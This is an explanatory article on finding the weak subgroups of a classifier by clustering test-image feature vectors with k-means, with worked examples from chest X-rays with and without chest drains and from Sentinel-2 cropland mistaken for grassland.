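# Finding the parts of a class that a model gets wrong by clustering its test images

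## How can a good score for a class hide examples the model gets wrong?

Slice discovery is the search for groups of examples that a machine-learning model does badly on and that nobody has labelled as groups. In its simplest form, an analyst uses an algorithm to sort all the test images of one class into clusters of similar images, then measures the model's accuracy in each cluster. Researchers turned to these methods because a classifier's results are usually reported as one score per class, which can look good even when the model fails on most examples of a particular kind.

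### What a class score averages over

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled examples, then evaluate it on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. A test example's known label is its class. The share of a class's test examples that the classifier labels correctly is the class accuracy, or recall. Medical papers call it sensitivity when the class is a disease.

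Most classes are broad. The class "dog" includes every breed, in any light and against any background. A subgroup is a kind of example within a class that can be defined in words, such as dogs in snow, and a person could pick out many of them. A slice is any subset of the test examples, however the analyst obtained it. It may match a subgroup or contain examples from several.

Suppose, to invent a case, that a test set holds 200 photographs of dogs, 150 of them on grass and 50 in snow. The classifier labels 96% of the first kind correctly and 40% of the second. That makes 144 plus 20 correct labels, 164 out of 200, and a class accuracy of 82%. The general rule is plain counting. If every example of a class belongs to exactly one subgroup, then

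class accuracy = (n₁/n) × a₁ + (n₂/n) × a₂ + …

where n is the number of examples in the class, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the subgroups, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. Class accuracy is the mean of the subgroup accuracies, weighted by size.

The performance gap for dogs in snow, class accuracy minus subgroup accuracy, is 42 points. A weak subgroup lowers the class score by its share of the class times the difference between its accuracy and that of the remaining examples. Here that is 0.25 × 56, or 14 points. If only one dog in twenty stood in snow, the loss would be 2.8 points and the class would score 93.2%, although the classifier would still be wrong about six in ten of the dogs in snow.

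Developers often look next at the confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each label the classifier can assign. Each cell counts the test examples with that combination. If the classifier labeled all 36 misclassified dogs "wolf", the dog row contains only the figures in the last line below.

| True class: dog | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "wolf" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
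| On grass (150) | 144 | 6 | 96% |
| In snow (50) | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| All dogs (200) | 164 | 36 | 82% |

That row shows a developer that the classifier confuses dogs with wolves, but not which dogs. A classifier that correctly labelled 123 of the dogs on grass and 41 of the dogs in snow, 82% of each group, would produce the same row. To tell the two classifiers apart, someone has to split the class, and the matrix doesn't show where to split it.

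### Hidden stratification in medical images

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for when a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs differently. They argued that medical labels are prone to this because a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ both in appearance and in what they mean for the patient.

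Their best-known case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air trapped around the lung presses it inwards. The detector was a neural network that reproduced a well-known published system for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes by eye and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner, himself a radiologist, then labelled each pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain.

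The study reports the result as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector of this kind gives each X-ray a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The detector's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Put as pairs of X-rays, it ranked 6 in 100 the wrong way round when the patient had a drain and 23 in 100 when the patient had none. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. (An 80:20 average of the two subgroup AUCs comes to about 0.91, above the overall 0.87, so the figures serve better as a comparison of two groups than as an exact breakdown of the total.)

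Such a detector would be useful for patients without a drain, because a drain means that a doctor has already found the collapsed lung and begun to treat it. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, and a hospital that bought the software to catch overlooked cases would be relying on it where it was weakest. The overall score came largely from patients who no longer needed the diagnosis. The test set reflected the X-rays that hospitals take, including those taken after a drain is put in, so the problem didn't come from careless sampling.

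A milder case in the same study involved a far better detector. A network for finding hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 0.981 on 643 fractures. On the 38 fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle, sensitivity was 0.900, so the network missed about one in ten of them, compared with about one in fifty overall. An estimate from 38 images is rough, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. The averaging rule can also be checked on these data. The study lists four fracture locations, with 169, 81, 319 and 29 images and sensitivities of 0.987, 0.911, 0.997 and 0.957. Weighted by size, they average 0.981, the same as the overall figure (45 of the 643 fractures fall outside the four locations). This average hides the low sensitivity on the 81 cervical fractures (0.911) because the 319 pertrochanteric ones (0.997) carry much more weight.

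The same problem occurs outside medical imaging. In a longer version under the same title, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tested CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five equally common subclasses. They trained a network on the broad labels alone. In some classes, accuracy on the worst subclass was more than 30 points below accuracy on the whole class. To check whether chance could explain this spread, they shuffled the subclass labels at random within each class, and the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average. In another trial, they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training images. Accuracy on dolphins dropped from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the whole class, marine mammals, dropped from 69% to 65%. The class score fell less mostly because dolphins are a fifth of the class, so a 14-point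 drop among them lowers the class score by only 2.8 points.

### Later detectors and the moving weak spot

Models newer than the 2019 detector have the same problem with chest drains. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that had learned from X-rays paired with written reports. Five did worse on collapsed lungs without drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-recall score that adjusts for how rare the disease is. The sixth detected collapsed lungs no better than chance. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) compared eight large pretrained image networks and concluded that classifiers built on them used chest drains as a shortcut. A drain was a strong clue in that data, since 74% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung showed one, against 11% of those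 without.

Some detectors don't have this gap. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) examined a commercial product whose training labels covered 124 findings, including drains. For simple pneumothorax, its AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for cases without a drain. This suggests that the gap is avoidable, but the result needs confirmation elsewhere because the manufacturer funded the study and employed most of its authors, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

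A more recent detector, from Fujifilm, had a different weak spot. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, checked it against CT scans of patients X-rayed lying down. The detector found 61.0% of the collapsed lungs. Drains made no visible difference, appearing in 45% of the cases it found and 42% of those it missed. But it found 97.4% of the large collapses and only 44.9% of the small ones. This is less alarming than the 2019 pattern, since doctors can often watch a small collapse without putting in a drain. Still, an auditor who knew the earlier study and checked only for drains would have found nothing wrong. The subgroup that matters changes between models and hospitals, so a list of known weak spots goes out of date.

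### Three ways to look for subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find subgroups that a model gets wrong. In the first, called schema completion, an expert lists the subgroups that matter before anyone sees the model's results, and annotators label the test set accordingly. The hip-fracture figures came from such labels. A professional body could agree on the list so that every developer reports the same subgroups. The method cannot reveal a subgroup that the expert did not think of, and a new treatment that leaves its own marks on an X-ray can make the list obsolete. It is also expensive, because the possible combinations of diagnosis, severity, patient and equipment soon become too many for any annotation budget.

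In error auditing, a person looks through the model's mistakes for something they have in common, as the radiologist did with the missing drains. No one has to guess the subgroups beforehand, and annotators need to label only the suspicious ones. But the method relies on what the auditor notices. A rare subgroup is easy to overlook even if the model gets nearly all of it wrong, because it accounts for only a few of the errors. Subtle visual differences are also harder to spot than a missing drain.

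In algorithmic measurement, a program proposes the groups, usually by clustering, and a person examines those with low accuracy. The auditor does not have to notice a pattern first, but someone must still work out what the images in a group share. The method misses any subgroup that is not distinct in the numbers being clustered. In the study's small trial, clustering partly separated images with drains from those without, but it gave little useful separation on a collection of bone X-rays.

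Those numbers come from a neural network. To label an image, a network first reduces it to a list of numbers, called its feature vector or embedding. The networks that Li and colleagues compared produce between 512 and 1,536 numbers per image. Treating the list as coordinates makes each image a point in a latent space, where nearby points are images that the network represents similarly. The network that computes the vectors is called the encoder, and it may be the classifier under test or another model.

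There is reason to expect hidden subgroups to show up in the classifier's feature vectors. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) points out that a classifier's final step computes the label from the feature vector alone. If two subgroups of a class had identically distributed feature vectors, the classifier would have to be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means that the vectors differ too, and a larger difference means that the subgroups are more separable. In one of the paper's examples, a network trained only to tell benign from malignant skin lesions separated benign images containing a brightly coloured patch from those without one, although the labels did not record patches. The argument covers only the tested classifier's own feature vectors, and it does not guarantee that a clustering algorithm will find a weak subgroup, which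 can lean towards the side of a continuous cloud of points nearer the wrong class without forming a separate clump.

### When no metadata exist

The case for clustering is strongest when analysts have little other information for dividing up a test set. They normally split it by metadata, the recorded facts about each example, such as a patient's age or the type of scanner, but often nobody has recorded these facts. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with information on age groups. Even good records may leave out the relevant facts. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata developers have.

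Bissoto and colleagues compared grouping by metadata with clustering on an unusually well-documented collection of chest X-rays, using a classifier that looks for enlarged hearts. Every group they formed from metadata had an accuracy of at least 0.80, while clustering, which didn't use the metadata, produced a group with an accuracy of 0.61. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of clustering. Their method used the classifier's predictions as well as feature vectors, and the classifier marked almost all the X-rays in the 0.61 group as diseased, so that group is partly a result of how they formed it. Another group is more relevant to failures within a class. It contained a high proportion of heavy men, and the classifier found only 10% of its enlarged hearts, compared with 47% in the whole test set. The metadata included sex and body mass index, but neither alone revealed the problem,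 because the classifier found 48% of the enlarged hearts in men and 47% in the most obese patients.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, an earlier study by the same group (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), found a cluster of 738 skin-lesion images on which a classifier was right only 5% of the time. Splitting the images by the recorded colour or size of the lesion had not exposed a failure on that scale. However, clustering doesn't describe what the images in a cluster share, and some of the chest X-ray clusters matched nothing in the records, leaving a specialist to work out from the images what, if anything, they had in common.

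## How does k-means divide a class into slices?

K-means is an algorithm that divides a set of points into k clusters so that each point lies close to the mean of its own cluster. The analyst chooses k. Run on the feature vectors of a single class, k-means produces k slices. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on X-rays in 2019, and Roscher, Rußwurm and colleagues (2023), in *Better, Not Just More*, did the same with satellite images. The procedure has six steps:

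1. Take every test example whose true label is the class in question, whether or not the classifier got it right.
2. Compute a feature vector for each example (the choice of encoder matters a good deal, and a later section deals with it).
3. Rescale the vectors or reduce their number of dimensions, if needed.
4. Run k-means on the vectors.
5. For each cluster, compute the share of examples that the classifier labelled correctly, and count the wrong labels it gave to the others.
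6. Look at the examples nearest the centre of each cluster, above all in the clusters with low accuracy, and try to work out what they have in common.

The first step is limited to one class because a trained classifier's feature vectors differ mainly by class, so k-means run on a whole test set would tend to recover the classes. In the fourth step, the algorithm receives only the vectors, not the classifier's labels. Any difference in accuracy between the clusters therefore comes from chance or from a link between how the encoder represents the images and how often the classifier fails on them.

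### The objective and the two steps

K-means tries to make one number as small as possible:

J = Σ ‖x − m(x)‖²

The sum runs over all the examples, x is an example's feature vector, and m(x) is the mean of the cluster that contains it. J is therefore the total squared distance from the points to their cluster means. Finding the division with the lowest possible J is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. The standard algorithm settles for repeated improvement. It begins with k centres, usually k of the data points picked at random, and then alternates between two steps:

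- Assignment: each point joins the cluster whose centre is nearest.
- Update: each centre moves to the mean of the points now in its cluster.

It stops when an assignment step moves no point.

Neither step can raise J. The assignment step gives every point the smallest squared distance on offer. For the update step, take a cluster of n points with mean m, and let z be any other place where its centre might stand. Then

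Σ ‖x − z‖² = Σ ‖x − m‖² + n‖z − m‖²

so moving the centre from z to m lowers the cluster's total by n‖z − m‖². Since J never rises and there are only finitely many ways to divide the points, the algorithm always comes to a stop.

### A round by hand

Suppose a test set contains eight photographs of dogs, and the encoder reduces each to two numbers. The classifier labels four of the photographs correctly. The analyst sets k to 2, and k-means randomly picks photographs C and D as the first centres.

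| Photo | Feature vector | Classifier's label | Squared distance to C | Squared distance to D | Joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | dog | 5 | 10 | C |
| B | (2, 1) | dog | 2 | 5 | C |
| C | (3, 2) | dog | 0 | 1 | C |
| D | (4, 2) | cat | 1 | 0 | D |
| E | (6, 5) | wolf | 18 | 13 | D |
| F | (7, 4) | wolf | 20 | 13 | D |
| G | (7, 6) | dog | 32 | 25 | D |
| H | (8, 5) | wolf | 34 | 25 | D |

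The smaller distances from each row add up to 83. The centres then move to the means of their groups, which are (2, 2) for A, B and C and (6.4, 4.4) for the other five points. This completes the first round, and J measured from the new centres is 22.4.

In the second round, D changes sides. Its squared distance is 4 to the centre at (2, 2) and 11.52 to the one at (6.4, 4.4), so it joins A, B and C. The centres move to (2.5, 2) and (7, 5), which brings J down to 11. A third assignment step moves nothing, and the algorithm stops. Only at this point does the analyst bring in the classifier's labels:

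| Slice | Photos | Correct | Accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A, B, C, D) | 4 | 3 | 75% | "cat" (1) |
| 2 (E, F, G, H) | 4 | 1 | 25% | "wolf" (3) |
| Whole class | 8 | 4 | 50% | "wolf" (3), "cat" (1) |

Slice 2 has a performance gap of 25 points and contains all three "wolf" errors. It also contains G, which the classifier got right. This is normal, because k-means groups images by similarity, not by error. With only four photographs in each slice, the difference could easily be chance. Real slices need far more examples before their accuracies can be trusted.

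### Random starts

The clusters k-means finds depend on its starting centres. Take four points at the corners of a long rectangle: (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1). Dividing them into a left pair and a right pair gives J = 1. But if the random start picks both left-hand corners, the two bottom points form one cluster and the two top points form the other. The centres move to (2, 0) and (2, 1), every point is still nearest to its own centre, and the algorithm stops with J = 16. This is a local optimum, because neither step can improve the division even though a much better one exists. Two of the six possible starting pairs lead there. If the rectangle were 40 units long, the bad division would have J = 1,600 and the good one would still have J = 1.

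Arthur and Vassilvitskii, in *k-means++*, proposed a better way to choose the starting centres. The first is a data point picked at random. Each further centre is also a data point, picked with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen, so the centres tend to start far apart. In the short rectangle, if the first centre is (0, 0), the other three corners have weights of 1, 16 and 17, so the chance of a bad start falls from one in three to one in 34.

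They proved that with this method J is on average at most 8(ln k + 2) times its lowest possible value. This bound is loose (about 29 times for k = 5), and their experimental results were much better. In one experiment, they generated 10,000 points in 25 well-separated blobs and ran each version 20 times with k = 25. J averaged about 48,050 from ordinary random starts and 15.8 from the spread-out ones. The best of the 20 ordinary runs still had a J of 25,735, so restarting many times didn't fix the problem. Once two starting centres land in one blob while two other blobs share a centre, the algorithm can rarely undo it. On a real set of cloud measurements, divided into ten clusters, the spread-out starts lowered J by about 19%.

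Quite different divisions can have nearly the same J, so a low J isn't enough to show which slices to trust. An analyst can run k-means from several starts and check whether the same images keep ending up together in a low-accuracy slice. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* describes a more formal version of this check for heart ultrasound, which uses a different clustering algorithm and combines the clusters from many random starts and settings into one consensus division.

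### How many slices?

J can't be used to choose k, because the lowest possible J keeps falling as k rises. Placing an extra centre on any point that doesn't already have one reduces that point's distance to zero and makes no other distance longer. For the eight dogs, the lowest possible J is 69.5 with one cluster, 11 with two, 6.7 with three and 4.5 with four. With eight clusters it is zero, because each slice is a single photograph.

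The elbow method, a common rule of thumb, plots J against k and picks the k where the curve bends most sharply. In the dog example, that is k = 2. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, objects that an elbow has no sound definition. The two axes measure different things, so stretching one, or plotting more values of k, can move the apparent bend. His plots also looked much the same for points in three clear clusters, evenly scattered points and a single round cloud.

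The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest one. Sarpe, Pietracaprina and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Distributed Silhouette Approximation*, give the formula for a point e as

s(e) = (b(e) − a(e)) / max{a(e), b(e)}

Here a(e) is the average distance from e to the other points in its cluster, and b(e) is the smallest average distance from e to the points of any other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 for a point deep inside a well-separated cluster and negative for a point that is closer, on average, to another cluster. A point alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention.

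For photograph D, the average distance to A, B and C is 2.13, and the average distance to the four photographs in slice 2 is 4.30. Its silhouette is (4.30 − 2.13) / 4.30, or 0.50, the lowest of the eight. The average over all eight is 0.66. The best division into three clusters puts A on its own and has an average of 0.49, so k = 2 is also the better choice by this score. Taking the k with the highest average is common practice, according to *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025). Calculating the silhouettes requires the distance between every pair of points, which is about half a million distances for a class with 1,000 test images. A computer handles that easily, but the number grows with the square of the class size.

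Schubert's tests suggest being more cautious about the silhouette than Sarpe and colleagues, who call it a highly effective and reliable way to choose k. On artificial data with three clusters, the silhouette correctly chose 3, and on data with 25 partly touching clusters it chose 21. It chose 4 for evenly scattered points, which contain no clusters, and 3 for a single round cloud. The right answer in both cases was 1, which the silhouette can't choose because b(e) doesn't exist without a second cluster. Of the methods Schubert compared, a corrected form of the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs how closely the centres fit the points against how many centres there are, chose the right number every time, including in these two cases. But these were simple artificial data, and feature vectors are harder.

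K-means set to produce four clusters will return four, whether the class contains four kinds of image, two, or a single continuous range. A slice is therefore not evidence that a subgroup exists, because it may be an arbitrary piece of a continuous range. Such a piece can still be useful, since accuracy may fall steadily from one end of the range to the other, and dividing the range will show that the model does worse on one side. But the slice's boundary is then arbitrary, and the analyst shouldn't expect a clear difference between images on either side of it.

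When the goal is to find errors, the best k depends on more than the number of natural clusters. With k = 2, a weak subgroup that makes up 5% of a class will almost certainly be lost among the other images in its slice. A larger k can separate it, although k-means often misses small groups even then, and it also makes the slices smaller and their accuracy less certain. Splitting a subgroup across three slices does less harm than losing it in a larger one, because all three should have low accuracy and similar wrong labels. This is a reason to try several values of k instead of relying on a score to choose one.

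### What counts as close

K-means uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which adds up squared differences over all the coordinates. A coordinate that ranges from 0 to 100 therefore affects the distance far more than one that ranges from 0 to 1, even if it is unrelated to the subgroups. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes this imbalance, but it also gives a coordinate that is mostly noise as much weight as the others.

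Reducing the number of dimensions carries a similar risk. The usual tool, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the data vary most, which may not be the ones that separate subgroups. Schubert gives an example with online newsgroup posts on five topics. After the texts were converted to numbers by a standard method and reduced to two dimensions, the information needed to tell the topics apart was gone.

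K-means also in effect treats clusters as round and equally wide, because it adds up squared distances in the same way everywhere. Schubert lists several arrangements in which it does badly, including a narrow group next to a wide one and groups with long or curved shapes.

Many analysts compare feature vectors by cosine similarity instead, which depends on the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

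Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, however long they are. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) notes that a vector's length may reflect quirks of the model unrelated to the content. To cluster by angle, an analyst can divide each vector by its length before running k-means. For vectors of length 1, squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos(x, y), so the two measures rank neighbours identically.

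The choice of measure can change the slices completely. In the dog example, B at (2, 1) and D at (4, 2) point in the same direction, and C and H nearly do. The best division by angle puts A on its own and the other seven photographs in a slice with 43% accuracy, so the slice with 25% accuracy disappears. Length was informative in this invented example but might be a nuisance in another. A weak slice that appears under only one measure may still be real, but the analyst has more reason to check it by looking at the images.

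### Distance in many dimensions

Two coordinates are easy to picture, but real feature vectors have hundreds, and distances become less informative as the number grows. Lopez Fune derives the effect from a simple model. Suppose that two vectors have m coordinates and that the squared differences between them are independent, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The distance between the vectors is then about √(mμ), which grows with m. Its typical deviation from that value, σ/(2√μ), does not grow. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative spread:

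relative spread ≈ σ / (2μ√m)

If every coordinate comes from a standard normal distribution, the squared difference between two vectors in one coordinate has mean μ = 2 and standard deviation σ = √8. With 512 coordinates, the distance between two random vectors is then about 32, give or take 1, so every point is almost equally far from every other. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate this with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions. Most were near 25 and none was below 20. A little noise is then enough to change which points are closest together. Cosine similarity has the same problem, because the angles between independent random vectors all approach 90 degrees as the number of dimensions grows.

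Unlike these random vectors, feature vectors have coordinates that depend on one another, and a network that has learned anything useful places similar images closer together than chance would. Nielsen and colleagues measured distances inside several language models and found no such concentration in some of the representations. The formula is a reason for concern about k-means on long vectors, but it doesn't predict how badly k-means will do.

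Turishcheva, Hansel and colleagues (2024), in *MNIST-Nd*, tested how vector length affects k-means, using vectors from trained networks. They encoded the same images of handwritten digits as vectors of six lengths, from 2 to 64 numbers. A supervised classifier could read the digit from the vectors about 90% of the time at every length, so the longer vectors had not lost the information. But the k-means clusters matched the digits less closely as the vectors grew longer. Runs from ten random starts also agreed less with one another, as did runs on different samples of the data. The experiment used one collection of images, and its groups overlapped by design, as real groups often do. The performance of Leiden, a graph-based method, declined less, so the problem was at least partly in k-means. Repeated runs are therefore more important for an analyst with 512 numbers per image.

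### The first test on X-rays

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could check k-means against subgroups that a radiologist had already labelled. They took all the test images of one class and clustered the feature vectors from just before the network's final output, with k set to 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn. For each k, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most, one high-error and one low-error. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart. They used the subgroup labels only at the end, to count how many images in each of the two clusters belonged to a known subgroup.

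| Class | Subgroup | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (chest X-rays) | Chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Abnormal (bone X-rays) | Hardware | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal (bone X-rays) | Degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

The method worked well on the chest X-rays. Ten random images from the high-error cluster would include, on average, about eight without a drain, compared with one or two from the low-error cluster. A radiologist would probably have spotted the pattern without knowing about it beforehand, although the study didn't test this.

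On the bone X-rays, the two clusters hardly differed, even though the network performed differently on subgroups of the "abnormal" class. That class includes images with hardware (implants such as plates and screws), fractures and worn joints. The network's AUC was 0.98 for images with hardware and 0.76 for degenerative disease, compared with 0.91 overall. Clustering may have missed this difference partly because the test set was small. It contained 714 cases, including normal ones, so at the higher values of k few clusters of abnormal images may have passed the minimum of 100. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also say that they tuned the settings only coarsely.

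The rule for choosing the pair may also have hidden that k-means partly separated the cases of degenerative disease. Both clusters contained more hardware than the class as a whole and far less degenerative disease. If the shares all refer to the same images, most of the degenerative cases must have been in clusters that the rule left out. The rule also tends to exaggerate the difference in error rates, even when chance is the only cause, because it picks the widest gap from several clusterings. A table of every slice, with its size, accuracy and wrong labels, avoids both problems.

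## What did clustering reveal about cropland mistaken for grassland in satellite images?

In the X-ray test, a radiologist had already labelled the subgroups, so the clusters could be checked against those labels. Most analysts have no such labels, and Roscher and colleagues had none when they clustered satellite images of farmland. Their classifier recognised every image in one cluster as cropland, but only one in ten in another.

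### The images and the two networks

The images come from the 2020 Data Fusion Contest (DFC2020), a public competition in mapping land cover. They were taken by Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites that record visible and infrared light in 13 bands. The organisers chose seven scenes, which were Khabarovsk in Russia, Mumbai, Kippa Ring in Australia, Mexico City, Bandar Anzali in Iran, the Black Forest and Cape Town (Robinson, Malkin and colleagues, 2021, *Global Land-Cover Mapping With Weak Supervision*). They cut the scenes into 6,114 non-overlapping patches. Each patch is 256 × 256 pixels, about 2.6 km on a side, and has a land-cover label for every pixel.

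Roscher and colleagues needed one label per patch, so they used the class with the most pixels. *Remote Sensing Image Classification with the SEN12MS Dataset* (2021) uses the same rule. The eight classes were forest, shrubland, grassland, wetlands, cropland, urban, barren land and water. They report splitting the patches at random into 4,000 for training, 1,128 for validation (choosing when to stop training) and 986 for testing. They tested a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. In another experiment in the study, the same setup labelled 66.53% of test patches correctly.

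The feature vectors came from a different ResNet-18, which turned each test patch into 512 numbers. This encoder had learned from the Sentinel-2 images in SEN12MS, a global collection of 180,662 patches, by contrastive learning. *Pixel-Wise Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Remote Sensing Images* (2026) describes the aim as bringing the vectors of similar samples closer together and making those of other samples less alike. No one has to supply class labels. In SimCLR, the version behind this encoder, a program makes two altered copies of each image in a batch, for example by cropping or flipping it. The network computes a vector for each copy. For a copy a whose partner is b, the loss is

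loss = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, z)/τ) ]

where s is cosine similarity, τ is a fixed positive number, and the sum runs over every other copy z in the batch, including b. Training adjusts the network to lower this loss.

For example, a batch of two images gives four copies. With τ set to 0.5, if a has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.2 and 0.1 to the copies of the other image, the fraction is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If its similarity to its partner were only 0.2, the loss would be 1.04. A pair can also be two separate images instead of altered copies of one. *Multimodal contrastive learning for remote sensing tasks* (2022) pairs a radar image with an ordinary Sentinel-2 image of the same place.

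Two altered copies of one image share a place and a date, while most other images in the batch come from elsewhere. Soil colour and the state of the vegetation therefore help the network match the copies, unless the alterations hide these features. An encoder trained this way is likely to place images from the same region and season close together, regardless of how the tested classifier labels them.

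### What the clusters contained

Roscher and colleagues ran k-means separately on the test patches of each class and looked at the results for water and cropland. The water patches split into rivers, lakes and open sea. These clusters matched subgroups that a person could name, but they did not expose a failure because the classifier recognised water accurately.

The confusion matrix showed that the classifier often mistook cropland for grassland. Clustering split the cropland images into two slices and showed that the mistakes were concentrated in one of them, where accuracy was 10%, compared with 100% in the other. Roscher and colleagues link the two slices to different climates or seasons.

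If these two slices make up the whole class, a class accuracy of 55% would mean they are the same size, and 82% would mean the good slice contains four fifths of the patches.

The study's text and captions omit details needed to judge the result. They do not state the number of clusters (k), the number of patches in either slice, or whether repeated runs of k-means produced the same clusters. The text describes the illustrated slices as "dominant", so there may have been smaller ones. It also gives no count of wrong labels for each slice, so the link between the 10% slice and grassland depends on the confusion matrix for the whole class.

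Ten per cent could mean 1 patch in 10 or 10 in 100. The slices may well be small, because Robinson and colleagues list cropland among the less frequent classes and the test set has only 986 patches. Even with ten patches in each slice, chance alone would rarely produce such a wide gap. But the exact percentages could change if the clustering were run with a different random start or a different k.

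### Why a field can look like a meadow

There is a physical reason why climate or season could decide whether a classifier mistakes cropland for grassland. Green leaves absorb red light for photosynthesis and reflect much of the near-infrared light that reaches them. Bare soil reflects the two more evenly. Remote-sensing specialists often combine the two bands into the normalised difference vegetation index, or NDVI:

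NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

Here NIR and red are the fractions of near-infrared and red light that the ground reflects. The reflectances in this table are invented but realistic in size.

| Time and climate | Cropland | NDVI | Grassland | NDVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, temperate | Green wheat (NIR 0.45, red 0.05) | 0.80 | Green pasture (NIR 0.40, red 0.05) | 0.78 |
| Autumn, temperate | Ploughed soil (NIR 0.25, red 0.18) | 0.16 | Green pasture (NIR 0.35, red 0.08) | 0.63 |
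| Dry season, dry climate | Stubble (NIR 0.30, red 0.19) | 0.22 | Dry grass (NIR 0.30, red 0.20) | 0.20 |

Wheat, barley and rice are grasses, so their young leaves look much like those in a pasture. After a harvest in a dry region, both cropland and grassland can be covered in dead stems with soil showing between them. A ploughed field is easy to recognise, but only until the next crop comes up. Whether you can tell cropland from grassland in a single image therefore depends on when the satellite took it.

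Fine detail doesn't help much in telling cropland from grassland, because Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are 10 metres wide and average over many rows of a crop. A network can learn to use the outlines of fields, which remain visible, but fenced pastures have straight edges too. The tested classifier received ten bands, which gave it more information than NDVI alone. Some of the bands that NDVI doesn't use respond to moisture in plants and soil, which can differ between a crop and a meadow that are equally green.

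Images from several dates make it easier to tell cropland from grassland, because a crop greens up, ripens and disappears at harvest, while a pasture usually changes more gradually. For farmland in Morocco, *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues, 2026) compared single-date images, image series and ready-made feature vectors that summarise a year of satellite data. Image series gave the highest accuracy for agricultural land cover, 0.93, followed closely by the feature vectors at 0.91. When the classifiers mapped whole areas, however, three kinds of input gave nearly the same accuracy, 0.85 to 0.86. According to the paper, field labels and images from different dates can also add "phenological noise", errors that arise because the plants were at another stage of growth, especially with fast-developing crops such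 as wheat and barley. The study supports the use of image series only indirectly, because its classes were bare soil, seasonal crops, trees, and trees with crops. Without a grassland class, it could not measure confusion between cropland and grassland.

Dimitrovski, Spasev and Kitanovski (2025), in *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning*, adapted CLIP, a large model that learns from images and their captions, to nine collections of aerial and satellite images, using at most 16 labelled examples per class. They report that it still systematically confused similar vegetation classes, so the difficulty persists in newer models. For the Sentinel-2 collection, however, they used only the red, green and blue bands, leaving out the near-infrared light that reveals living plants, so their result doesn't show how large the difficulty would be for a model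 with all the bands.

### Climate, season or place

The physical explanation makes a seasonal difference between the two cropland slices plausible, but the slices could just as well be different regions. The contest's organisers list one season for each scene. If k-means put the fields around Mumbai in one slice and those in the Black Forest in the other, the slices would differ in season, but also in climate, soil, crops and field size. Someone who saw brown fields in one slice and green fields in the other might call the difference seasonal, though any of these factors could be causing the errors.

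K-means readily sorts satellite images by place, even with very simple features. In an early study of SEN12MS, *Model Generalization in Deep Learning Applications for Land Cover Mapping*, Hu, Robinson and Dilkina (2021) described each patch by its average brightness in ten bands and divided the whole collection into 16 clusters. Two clusters of desert came almost entirely from Africa and Asia, and two of snow and tundra came only from North America. Roscher and colleagues found that average red and near-infrared reflectance also varied systematically by region across the seven contest scenes.

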